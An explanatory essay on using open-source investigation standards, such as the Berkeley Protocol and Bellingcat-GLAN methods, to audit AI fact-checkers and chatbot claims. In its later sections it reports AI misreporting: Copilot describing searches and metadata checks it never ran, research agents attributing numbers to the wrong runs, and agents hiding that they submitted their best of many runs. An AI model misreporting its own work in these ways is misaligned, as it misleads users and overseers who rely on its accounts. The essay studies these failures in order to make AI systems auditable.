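# Open-source investigation standards as a template for auditing AI factual claims

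## What open-source investigators do and what an AI verifier does

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from information that any member of the public can lawfully see, buy or request, such as social media posts, videos, satellite images and government data. It is unrelated to open-source software. Journalists, human rights groups and United Nations inquiries use the method, often for events they cannot reach in person, and have written rules for it. A central text is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. AI systems called verifiers now attempt a similar job. They receive a factual claim, gather evidence and return a verdict. The investigators' rules could serve as a template for building verifiers and for checking what any AI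 system asserts.

### A market strike in Yemen

On 15 March 2016 bombs hit a crowded market at al-Khamis, in the Mastaba district of north-western Yemen. Video of smoking wreckage and bodies went online the same day. Anyone who wants to rely on such a video needs to find out who posted it first, whether someone altered or cut the file, where and when it was filmed, and whether it shows what the caption claims.

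Bellingcat's *The al-Khamis Market Strike* (2019) illustrates most of this work. One video came from the media centre of Ansar Allah, the Houthi movement, which held the area and was a party to the war. The video had cuts, and the investigators noted that it showed no second crater and nobody clearly identifiable as a Houthi fighter. To locate the strike, they joined stills from the video into a panorama and matched two buildings and a covered row of stalls to a satellite image from 3 March. All accounts gave the same date. Short shadows in the footage suggested the middle of the day. The broadcaster Al Masirah tweeted about the bombing at 11:33 local time, which indicated that the strike happened somewhat earlier than the "around noon" given in most reports.

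Establishing what the pictures showed took more work. The footage contains only one clear crater, so for the second bomb the investigators relied on the pattern of damage and on accounts that the UN and Human Rights Watch had gathered at the site. Published death tolls ranged from 100 to 131. The Saudi-led coalition acknowledged the strike, but its investigating body said that the target was a gathering of fighters and that the market was active only on Thursdays, whereas the 15th was a Tuesday. But satellite images from days other than Thursday showed activity beside the road, and photographs from the day after the strike showed fruit and vegetables strewn across the blast area. It remained unclear whether any of the dead were fighters. One witness told Human Rights Watch of about ten fighters, but its researchers could not confirm this with anyone else.

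Bellingcat, a collective of researchers and journalists that began work in 2014, is one of many groups that do open-source investigations. Airwars records reports of civilian harm from air strikes. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have staff for this work, as do the newsrooms of the New York Times and the BBC. UN fact-finding missions combine it with interviews. EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes a case in which BBC journalists authenticated videos from the fall of the Sudanese city of el-Fasher.

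An investigation can also be small. In July 2024 a Telegram channel that favours the RSF, a Sudanese paramilitary force, posted a video of a wrecked market near Khartoum and blamed a drone. In Sudan Witness' *Alleged drone strike hits Jebel Aulia market*, investigators traced the footage to a particular street, counted five dead, and found dark marks on the ground there in a satellite image. They still called the strike "alleged" because the footage showed only the aftermath, which seldom identifies the weapon by itself.

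### The Berkeley Protocol

The Protocol grew out of a meeting at Berkeley in 2009, where the Human Rights Center brought together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists. Workshops in Bellagio, Essex and The Hague followed, as did more than 150 consultations with experts. Its sponsors launched an advance version on 1 December 2020, at an online event that the Nuremberg Academy co-organised. The event marked 75 years since the Nuremberg trials and the first use of film as evidence in an international court. The final edition is dated 2022 and exists in the six official UN languages.

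The Protocol's sponsors had courts in mind. Human rights bodies had been using online material largely ad hoc, but a prosecutor who wants a judge to admit a video usually has to establish that it is authentic and account for everyone who has held it. Two of the Protocol's coordinators, Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman, give another reason in *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, published in Articles of War. The war in Syria, they write, had produced more hours of video than the war had lasted, and many untrained people had begun to investigate it. The Protocol sets out a process in six phases. It recommends no particular software, because tools go out of date.

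1. Online inquiry. Investigators search for new material from a written research question, or monitor accounts they already know. They log the terms and search engines that led to each relevant item, and they keep assumptions apart from established facts. For al-Khamis, Bellingcat searched English and Arabic versions of the place names together with words such as "airstrike".
2. Preliminary assessment. Before saving anything, they ask whether the item is relevant, whether it is reliable on its face, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what duties come with holding it. Graphic footage can be strong evidence, and it is also among the material that platforms are most likely to remove.
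3. Collection. They capture the item and the page around it, in a form as close to the original as possible.
4. Preservation. They store an untouched copy and keep its chain of custody, the dated record of who held the item and what they did to it.
5. Verification. They test whether the information is accurate.
6. Investigative analysis. They combine items into findings, for instance by mapping incidents or comparing images, and identify what is still missing.

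Investigators usually return to the first phase after the last, so the Protocol draws the process as a cycle. It also calls for documentation in every phase, which lets an outsider retrace the work.

### Source, file and content

The Protocol divides verification into three parts. In source analysis, investigators examine the person or account behind an item. They check whether the source's other posts suggest that they are in the country they describe, who pays them, and how close they are to a party in the conflict. In technical analysis, investigators check the file for signs of alteration and read its metadata, the data stored with a file about its creation and history. Platforms often strip metadata from uploaded videos, so missing metadata proves little.

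Content analysis examines what the item shows. It includes geolocation (working out where a camera stood or an event took place) and chronolocation (working out or corroborating when). Investigators check whether the item contradicts itself and whether anything is missing from it, and they look for corroboration from information outside the item. Under the Protocol, they also compare the results for source, file and content with one another.

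How much an unknown source matters depends on what else about an item can be checked. Under the Protocol, failure to identify an author is not generally critical, because there are other ways to authenticate an item. At al-Khamis, for example, the buildings could be matched to a map, so the uploader's identity mattered less. The source mattered more in Koenig and Freeman's main example, a 2014 YouTube video titled "Syrian Hero Boy" that appeared to show a boy rescuing a girl under gunfire. A Norwegian filmmaker had staged it in Malta, on a former set of the film *Gladiator*. The dusty street in the video might have been in several countries, which left the source as the main thing to test. A BBC reporter who examined the scene could not place it in Aleppo but was sure that it came from somewhere in Syria. Many of the journalists who avoided the mistake had declined to run the video because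 they could not verify its source.

Checking whether an image is authentic is separate from checking the event it is said to show, as two cases from Iran illustrate. Iranian authorities said that an attack on a school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026 killed 168 people, and a picture said to show the victims' graves spread online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced the picture to the earliest copy it could find. The person who posted that copy described it as AI-generated, and a forensic expert reached the same conclusion. Although the picture was fake, satellite images showed strike damage around a school in Minab. *Incident 1493* in the AI Incident Database concerns a different photograph of the Minab graves, which was authentic. Google's Gemini and the chatbot Grok reportedly attributed it to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia, but researchers used satellite imagery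 to confirm that it was taken in Minab.

### How an AI verifier works

AI verifiers for text commonly extract the claims, retrieve evidence, then write a justification and a verdict, which is the order set out in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026). They split the text into claims first because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) notes, people often pack several assertions into one sentence. For example, "Two bombs hit the market on Thursday and killed 100 soldiers" gives a number of bombs, a place, a day, a death toll and a description of the dead, each of which can be right or wrong independently.

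*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines the later steps separately. Its verifier retrieves passages, decides whether to search again, selects at most eight passages, and gives them to a language model to judge the claim. In an invented example, the claim is that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The third shares no content word with the claim except the country, so a single search may miss it. The model returns a verdict (supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence) and marks which passages support or contradict the claim. Fixed rules then check the reply. For example, a "supported" verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked as supporting with a confidence of 0.6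 or more.

An AI verifier can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours them, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict field read "supported". The checking rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

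Similar failures occurred with other claims. The researchers first tested 293 claims against small collections built from the known evidence. One search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims with a definite true-or-false answer, even though the model had everything it needed for 33 of them. The model declined to decide on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its decision on the other 18. Accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 percentage points when the researchers switched to the full source collections. The main experiments used one small open-weights model, and stronger models may well do better, though both kinds of failure also appeared when ten models from eight families judged identical passages.

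Such a verifier does much less than an investigator. The judging model's reply has no field for who wrote a passage, when, or with what interest, so the source goes largely unexamined. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) compares automated pipelines with the nine stages of professional fact-checking, which run from monitoring public debate to correcting a published verdict and intervening. Automated systems mostly lack two of those stages: putting a claim into checkable form, and revising a verdict when the evidence changes. For images, fact-checkers also check five "pillars" (provenance, source, date, location and motivation), which are similar to the Protocol's own list.

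Research on the subject is similarly uneven. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that they covered collection and analysis well, but verification and reporting much less. It recommends that AI systems help gather and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verifying it. That advice is based on how little researchers have measured, and it doesn't establish how well a current system would verify material.

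### Two uses of the standards

The investigators' rules can serve as instructions for an AI verifier. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) illustrates what can happen without them. Users had asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented as Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion. Grok alternately denied and confirmed the destruction, sometimes within the same minute, and in some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. A verifier required to establish the video's origin and location before judging the event would at least have had to show which step failed.

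The same rules can also guide an audit, a check by someone else, from recorded evidence, of whether an AI system's claims are true and supported. The auditors may be people. Full Fact staff put false claims that were circulating online to several chatbots and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models they asked, for example, called an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window real. (Thirty-nine is a count, and says nothing about how often the chatbots were right.)

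An auditor can also be a program. The one in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) breaks a language model's text into claims, finds the five most relevant Wikipedia pages for each, selects the five most relevant passages, and has a second model label the claim "supported" or "not supported". A true claim can fail this test if Wikipedia doesn't cover it. The program is itself an AI verifier, so its errors carry over into the audit.

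An instruction to a verifier is useful if the system can follow it and gets more answers right as a result, but an auditor needs something to inspect afterwards. Kekatos and colleagues see this as the main gap, because automated checkers generally leave no independently checkable record of which document settled the question or what would have changed the verdict. Human fact-checkers who sign the profession's code of principles must give their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the check. The Protocol goes further because it was written with courts in mind, and it acknowledges that its documentation requirements may exceed those of journalism. Few chatbot answers would justify the full procedure, so it matters which parts catch errors with reasonable effort.

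### The likelihood ratio

To compare rules on that basis it helps to have a measure of how much a piece of evidence is worth. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

In an invented example, a video shows a blue canopy, and its caption names a market that has a long blue canopy. The chance of seeing the canopy is 0.8 if the caption is true and 0.04 if the video comes from some other market. The ratio of these chances is 0.8 / 0.04 = 20. An investigator who had given the caption a one-in-five chance of being true started from odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Rubble in the same video would be just as likely in any other bombed market, so its ratio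 is 1 and the odds don't change. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

A verifier's verdict is evidence of the same kind. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones (its false-acceptance rate). The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is then 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If half of incoming claims are true, an accepted claim has a 75% chance of being true. If only one in ten is true, acceptance raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so an accepted claim has only a 25% chance of being true.

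## Tracing a claim to its source and keeping a record

### Finding and judging the source

The value of a post or video as evidence depends partly on where it came from. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, begins source analysis with attribution, which means finding the right source to assess. The source may be a website, an account, or the person who made or uploaded the item, and these often differ. If a news channel reposts a clip from an account whose owner got it from a neighbour, an investigator can learn little about the neighbour from the channel's reputation. Attribution sometimes requires offline enquiries, and it isn't always possible.

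Investigators also try to establish provenance, the origin of an item or the earliest copy of it that they can find. Under the Protocol, they write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because the uploader or the platform may have deleted an earlier copy before anyone searched for it. The item may also have been shared by email or in private messaging groups before it became public. If one person emails a photograph to another, who posts it, searches will lead to the poster rather than the original sender. The photograph may be older than its earliest known copy, but the date of that copy is still useful for ruling out later events. For example, a photograph that was already online in 2019 can't show an attack in 2024.

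Investigators can sometimes trace content to the person who made it. In an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), journalists traced a picture with more than a million views to a web developer in the Philippines, who said he had made it "for fun" with the image generator in Google's Gemini.

Besides checking a source's other posts, income and ties to the conflict, investigators consider how specific its claim is. "Two bombs hit the market at 11:30" gives them a number, a place and a time to check, whereas "the enemy is bombing civilians" gives them almost nothing to check. They also generally give more weight to a text written during the events than to one written long afterwards, though this is hard to apply to a page without a reliable date.

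A poor source can still post good evidence. If a warring party would blame its enemy whatever had happened, its accusation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but its video of the wreckage may still be good evidence, as at al-Khamis. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) divide material on this basis in their *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022). Examinable content, such as a video, a satellite image or a flight log, is material that an investigator can test. Descriptive content, such as a news article or a published witness statement, recounts events and may be very reliable, but the investigator can't examine it in the same way. A single post can contain both. A video of an explosion with the caption "school full of children bombed today" can serve in court as evidence of what it shows, but it can't prove the caption,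 because nobody can ask the person who wrote it how they knew.

A text-based AI verifier retrieves mostly descriptive material, so it needs source analysis more than an investigator with a well-located video does. Yet the verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues tested had no field for who wrote a passage or when. Such a system can also mistake several reports that rest on one origin (circular reporting) for agreement.

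### Saving a copy

Online material disappears, so investigators often have to save an item before they have finished tracing it. If a platform or user seems likely to remove it, they capture the most reliable version they know of and go on looking for an earlier or better one. The Protocol gives three things as the minimum for providing evidence in court:

- the web address;
- the page's HTML source code, which contains much more than the visible page;
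- an image of the full page, with the date and time of capture.

A screenshot alone is weak evidence, because anyone can edit a page's text in their browser before taking it. Good practice is to save the media files as well, with their metadata, any relevant comments and details of the account. Investigators also record who collected the item and from which IP address. They synchronise the computer's clock with a time server, since the timestamps in the capture depend on it.

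The last thing to add is a hash value, a string of letters and digits that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the hash from the day of collection matches the hash of the file that a court receives, the file has almost certainly not changed. This depends on using a currently accepted hash function, because with some older ones, such as MD5, a forger can construct two different files with the same hash.

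A hash can't show who made a file or what happened to it before collection. If someone had hashed "Syrian Hero Boy", a video that a filmmaker staged in Malta, on the day it went online, the hash would still match today even though the rescue was staged. Hashes are also a poor way to find copies, because a platform that recompresses a video changes its hash even though viewers see the same scene.

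Hashes also need protecting, because someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can make the two match. On the Protocol's collection form, investigators therefore list the hash of each file in a package, then record a hash of the list itself. To hide a change to one file, someone would have to change the list too, which would change the list's hash. This works best if someone outside the investigation also holds a copy of the list's hash.

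Investigators keep the untouched file as the evidentiary copy and do their analysis on working copies, which they store separately. If they brighten a frame to read a shop sign, they note the change. IT specialists usually advise keeping at least three copies, on two kinds of storage, with one in another place. Storage media decay, so archivists also recheck the hashes of random samples.

The chain of custody begins when investigators download a video, so they can use it to answer an accusation that they doctored the video. If the uploader is accused of doctoring it, the investigators have to rely on their analysis of the source, the file and the content.

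The search log covers the step before the download. Investigators should write it as they search, if they can. The Protocol doesn't require them to save every search result, which would take a lot of work and prove little. If they use automated monitoring tools, they should record each tool's name, its version, and what they entered into it. Auditors can apply this last rule directly to AI systems.

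### The GLAN-Bellingcat steps

The Protocol gives principles, and each organisation has to turn them into procedures. Bellingcat and GLAN had started on theirs in 2018, before the Protocol appeared, with a review of the rules of evidence. They tried out drafts on air strikes in Yemen and in a mock court hearing, reviewed the method again once the Protocol was out, and published the version for Ukraine in December 2022. An investigator who follows it collects material in roughly this order:

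1. They work on an encrypted device that they don't use for anything personal, with research accounts that they have listed in a shared sheet. They connect through a virtual private network, normally with an exit point in the United States because search engines restrict some results in Europe.
2. They open a folder under the incident's number, with a document for research notes and a sheet for links.
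3. They switch on Hunchly, a browser extension that saves every page they visit in that window. They may not edit its record themselves. If something personal gets in, they go to the lead researcher, who can note the removal.
4. They search, and write down the terms, small variations and search engines. If the purpose of a search isn't obvious, they explain it. They must also look for facts that might excuse an attack, such as soldiers or weapons nearby.
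5. They trace each examinable item to its earliest online source and cite that user, even if they first saw the item elsewhere. If a later version is longer or sharper, they save it too. If an earlier copy turns up afterwards, they add it and record the change.
6. They enter every link that may be relevant in a sheet from which Mnemonic, a separate archiving organisation, preserves the content. If in doubt, they can enter the link anyway.
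7. At the end of a session they save their links and leads, upload what they want to keep, switch Hunchly off and delete the downloads from the laptop.

Two of these steps limit the investigator's control over the record. Hunchly saves a page whether or not the investigator thinks it matters, and Mnemonic holds copies that the investigator can't secretly change. An earlier version, Bellingcat and GLAN's *Yemen Methodology & Collection Protocol*, assigned preservation to another archive, Yemeni Archive, expressly to keep it separate from the investigators.

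Investigators keep a record because their evidence may be challenged at a trial. Defence lawyers can ask how they found a video, and a defendant is usually entitled to background material that weakens the prosecution's case. This could include a conversation in which investigators agreed to ignore an inconvenient item. The search log also shows whether they looked for innocent explanations.

A reviewer needs the saved pages as well as the search terms, because a log of search terms doesn't make a search repeatable. One investigator with a new research account saw mainstream outlets such as the BBC for about a week before the algorithms began showing him the local Ukrainian and Russian posts he wanted. A colleague who entered the same words on another account might have seen quite different results.

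The method is slow. It requires money for devices, secure storage and investigators who can take their time, and Bellingcat and GLAN accept that it may not suit groups with a lot of data to process. Software can do some of the work. Bellingcat's *Auto Archiver*, for example, saves online content automatically.

### How AI assistants cite their sources

AI assistants often attach links to their answers, and a reader may assume from these that the assistant has traced each claim to a source. Two tests from 2025 suggest that this assumption was unreliable.

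For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in late May and early June, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31%, meaning that the answer cited a source that didn't support the claim, gave no source, or described its sources wrongly or in a way nobody could check. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Overall, 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind. These figures may not apply to other kinds of question, because the assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' material where possible and the broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers.

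Gemini's answer to a Radio France question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute shows how hard a claim can be to trace. Gemini attributed part of the answer to a satirical Radio France programme, but the link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. It attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page and gave no link. The Wikipedia page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a Le Monde article, which was behind a paywall. An investigator would have had to trace the claim to its original source before using it, or say that they couldn't.

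*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on provenance. The center gave them ten published photographs by press photographers and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer.

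Most of the chatbots searched with a written description of the picture instead of the picture itself, and the same description can fit many other pictures. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen in Morocco wrecked by an earthquake for one in Ukraine damaged by shelling, because both photographs showed a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok identified a flooded street near Valencia as Venice because somebody's shirt read "Venice Beach". Getting the place wrong often led a chatbot to get the date and the photographer wrong too.

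Every model also labeled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. GPT-5 did so with a Reuters picture of destruction in Gaza, on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy at a reputable outlet. Even if the model had run such a search, failing to find a copy wouldn't show that none exists. The Protocol's wording on first copies guards against this mistake.

Some results were already improving. GPT-5, which the Tow Center added when it came out that August, did better than the earlier models, apparently because it sometimes searched with the image. It still got the full provenance right only a little over a quarter of the time. At the BBC, which had run a similar study a few months earlier, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests. Mistakes of this kind still occurred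 in 2026, as with the authentic photograph of the Minab graves, but an error rate can't be calculated from individual cases.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied much newer systems and an error that is harder to spot. It drew on *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, ran their own experiments and wrote papers about them. The release includes all 135 papers and the agents' working files, so an outsider can compare a reported number with the run that supposedly produced it. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had graded every paper four times and passed only 21 for research integrity.

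"Fabrication", a common description of such failures, is a poor fit for the judge's detailed verdicts. Papers failed the criteria on whether the paper matched the code 52% of the time and those on whether numbers could be traced 38% of the time, but they failed the criteria on hard-coded values and on the use of outside code only about 1% of the time. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

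The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result in the agent's files and found no source for 6. The remaining 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. Even the missing ones weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it. The errors took several forms:

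| Error | What the paper reported | Where the number occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline run, used for comparison |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three runs | A single run, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
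| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The result for a different arm of the experiment |
| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | An encoder result of 0.1000 | A configuration value |

The two labellers belonged to the research team but couldn't see the automatic checker's decisions. After one of them corrected four labels that broke the written rules, they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both had labelled.

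An obvious automatic test looks for a reported number anywhere in the agent's result files. The researchers tried this on papers that they had held out until the checking rules were final. The test accepted every traceable number, but it also accepted 87% of the unsupported ones, a specificity of only 13%. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.87 = 1.15, so it hardly changes the odds that the claim is right. The files contain so many numbers that when the researchers shifted the last digit of reported numbers by seven, which made them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something. A web search for a death toll of 100 has the same weakness, because an article about another air strike may give that figure.

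The researchers' own checker also tests whether the label fits. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words attached to a matching entry in the result files (E), such as a column heading and a file name:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and C ∪ E contains every word that occurs in either. Suppose the text around the number has 16 different words and the label has 6, with 4 in both. C ∪ E then has 18 words, and the score is 4 / (√18 × √16), or about 0.24. The strict version of the checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which differ from the reported number only in the last digits, and certifies the claim only if the reported number scores higher than all of them. The checker ignores the agent's own prose, notes and code, since writing a number down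 doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

In one paper, the entropy of a system rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match in the files was 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, so the checker certified the claim. The encoder result of 0.1000 in the table above matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the result.

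On the held-out papers, 95% of the numbers that the strict checker certified were traceable (its precision), compared with 69% for simple matching. About two thirds of all the numbers were traceable, which is odds of 2 to 1. Among certified numbers the odds were 19 to 1, roughly ten times as high. But the checker certified only 29 numbers, so its precision could plausibly be as low as 85%, which would make the odds about three times as high.

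The trade-off is lower recall. The checker certified only 34% of the traceable numbers, whereas simple matching accepted all of them. Of the numbers it didn't certify, 57% were traceable. A missing certificate therefore lowers the odds that a number is traceable only from about 2 to 1 to about 4 to 3. That is enough reason for someone to check the number, but weak evidence that it is false. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. Thirteen had scored just under the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once. In 18 cases a wrong entry had scored higher than the right one, and in the other 6 the decoys had matched equally well.

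The researchers also tested an AI verifier, giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same written guide and candidate entries that the human labellers had seen. Across all 211 numbers, it recognised 95% of the traceable ones, more than the checker did, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were traceable. A sensible approach is to let the checker certify what it can and use the language model to sort the rest for people to review.

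The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% for another OpenAI agent, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. One of those seven, Claude Opus 5.5, had 14% certified, although the judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it looked mainly at the headline results. An auditor could easily avoid this problem by sampling less prominent claims too.

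Verdicts also varied with the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of 30 papers for integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Both models were also among the agents being evaluated. The study covers a single benchmark in which agents left machine-readable files, and evidence from the open web is rarely so well labelled. A certificate shows only that a number matches a recorded result, so the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

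### What an AI verifier should record

An auditor can do this kind of check only if the evidence still exists. For a verifier that searches the web, this means the pages as they stood when the system read them, since the live versions may have changed. Adapting the investigators' rules to such a system gives a record with the following contents:

- the claim as the verifier received it, and any smaller claims into which it split the text;
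- the model's name, exact version and settings, and the full text of every prompt, including the operator's standing instructions;
- every tool call in order, with the tool's name and version, the input, the time and the complete output;
- a saved copy of each page, with its address, time of capture and hash, and the passage that the verifier cited;
- the model's unedited reply, the final verdict, and any rule that turned one into the other.

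Product names are too vague for the second item. The Tow Center tested two models both called ChatGPT, and one did clearly better. Prompts matter because a short instruction can change which sources an assistant uses, as the broadcasters intended when they asked for their own material. The unedited reply helps locate a fault. In the Labor Day example from Pavlíček and colleagues, someone who saw only the final verdict, "not enough information", would probably have blamed the search, although the search had worked.

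Saving every search result takes a lot of work, so human investigators don't have to do it. Software can save the results automatically, so there is less reason to exempt an automated verifier. Searches that found nothing also belong in the record, because they show whether the system looked for evidence against its verdict.

The program that runs the model should write the record, and the model shouldn't be able to edit it. Hunchly keeps a similar record for investigators, who may misremember which pages they visited. If the verifier's operator has an interest in the result, the hashes should go to someone else. Even with a full record, an auditor won't always be able to repeat a run and get the same answer. Grok, for example, both denied and confirmed the destruction of Ben Gurion airport within a minute. But the auditor can still see what happened in the run that produced the verdict.

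A model's written reasoning may look like a record of this kind, since it often lists searches and comparisons, but it can describe steps the model never took. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot received a screenshot of a photograph from the earthquake in Myanmar. Its answer described extracting the file's metadata, running the image through three search engines, using a Bellingcat tool that analyses shadows, and searching US copyright records. It concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot contained no such metadata, and Copilot hadn't run the checks. A reader who saw only the answer might have found it unusually thorough, but a log of tool calls would have shown at once that the searches were missing. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots misreported their steps on several occasions but couldn't say how often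 this happens.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. The papers in *Into the Unknown* are the agents' own accounts of their work, and the most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the account and the files. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in their reports only in passing or not at all, although the transcripts of their work showed that they were aware of it.

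In these cases, a report misdescribes actions that a log can show. It is harder to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it arrived at an answer internally. Experiments from 2023, cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, had already found that it does not always do so. In 2025, researchers at Arizona State University described the apparent structure of such reasoning as potentially "a mirage", but they found that the reasoning is fragile, which is a slightly different problem.

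The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help an auditor decide where to look. Bellingcat and GLAN use their investigators' notes in much the same way, to explain why an item matters, and treat the item itself as the evidence. A log of tool calls shows which pages a model received, but not which of them affected its verdict. Even so, an auditor can read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the verdict without knowing how the model reached it.

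## Establishing where an image was taken

An investigator who searches for the first copy of a photograph may find only an anonymous account. The picture can still show where the photographer stood, and anyone with a map can check the answer. Bellingcat's *Geolocating Venezuelan Lawmakers In Europe* (2020) located two pictures of the lawmakers that had been online for months. The lawmakers had admitted to visiting Spain and Italy, but the pictures were taken in Bulgaria and Switzerland, which helped the news site Armando.Info show that they had made other stops in secret.

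### From a region to an exact spot

Investigators use different tools, but a careful geolocation goes through roughly these steps:

1. They list what they can see, including small things such as road markings, electricity poles and the outline of hills, before they settle on a place.
2. They use the list to narrow the search to a country or region.
3. They look for candidate sites there, for instance by searching for a shop name or following a coast road on a satellite map.
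4. At each candidate, they compare the picture with satellite or street-level imagery. They check the features and also where these stand relative to one another.
5. They look for anything that doesn't fit.
6. They ask whether another site would fit just as well.
7. A second person repeats the work, preferably without knowing the first answer, because a suggested place can bias the check.

Radu Casapu is very good at the second step. He won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where Google Street View images come from. Georgia Tech (2026), where he studies, describes how he placed a picture of a country road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which left northern Portugal and Galicia, the Spanish region just north of it. The signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain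 but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. He needed both of the last two clues, because the trees fit both countries and the signposts fit all of Spain.

Casapu starts with roads and poles because they often look the same throughout a country, then turns to vegetation and architecture. His answer, Galicia, was correct and would have scored well in the game. But Galicia covers almost 30,000 square kilometres, so an investigator would still have to find the road.

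In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues used a street photograph from Copenhagen to test vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text). The photograph shows a mural with a slogan in Danish, a shop called Nordic Abaya, and a bus stop whose display reads "Nørrebrogade". The slogan points to Denmark. The display names a long street in Copenhagen, though a bus display may also name a place further along the route. The shop narrows the search to one address, unless it has moved or has a second branch.

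An investigator would then open street-level imagery at that address and check that the mural, the shopfront and the bus stop appear in the same order and on the same sides of the road as in the photo. To find the exact camera position, the investigator looks for objects that line up in the photo. If the bus stop hides one edge of the mural, the photographer stood on the line that runs from that edge through the bus stop. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the photographer stood where the two lines cross.

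Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified both the street and the viewpoint. Its answer described cross-checks against maps and Street View, but the prompt only told it to alternate observations with inferences, and the paper's description of the experiment mentions no map tool. Anyone relying on the answer would have to compare the image with maps and Street View themselves.

Investigators have to judge whether a mismatch rules a site out. A building missing from a satellite image may have gone up after the satellite passed, so investigators look for imagery taken close to the date of the photograph. At al-Khamis, the satellite image was taken only twelve days before the strike. A hill or river bend in the wrong place is much harder to explain and usually rules the site out.

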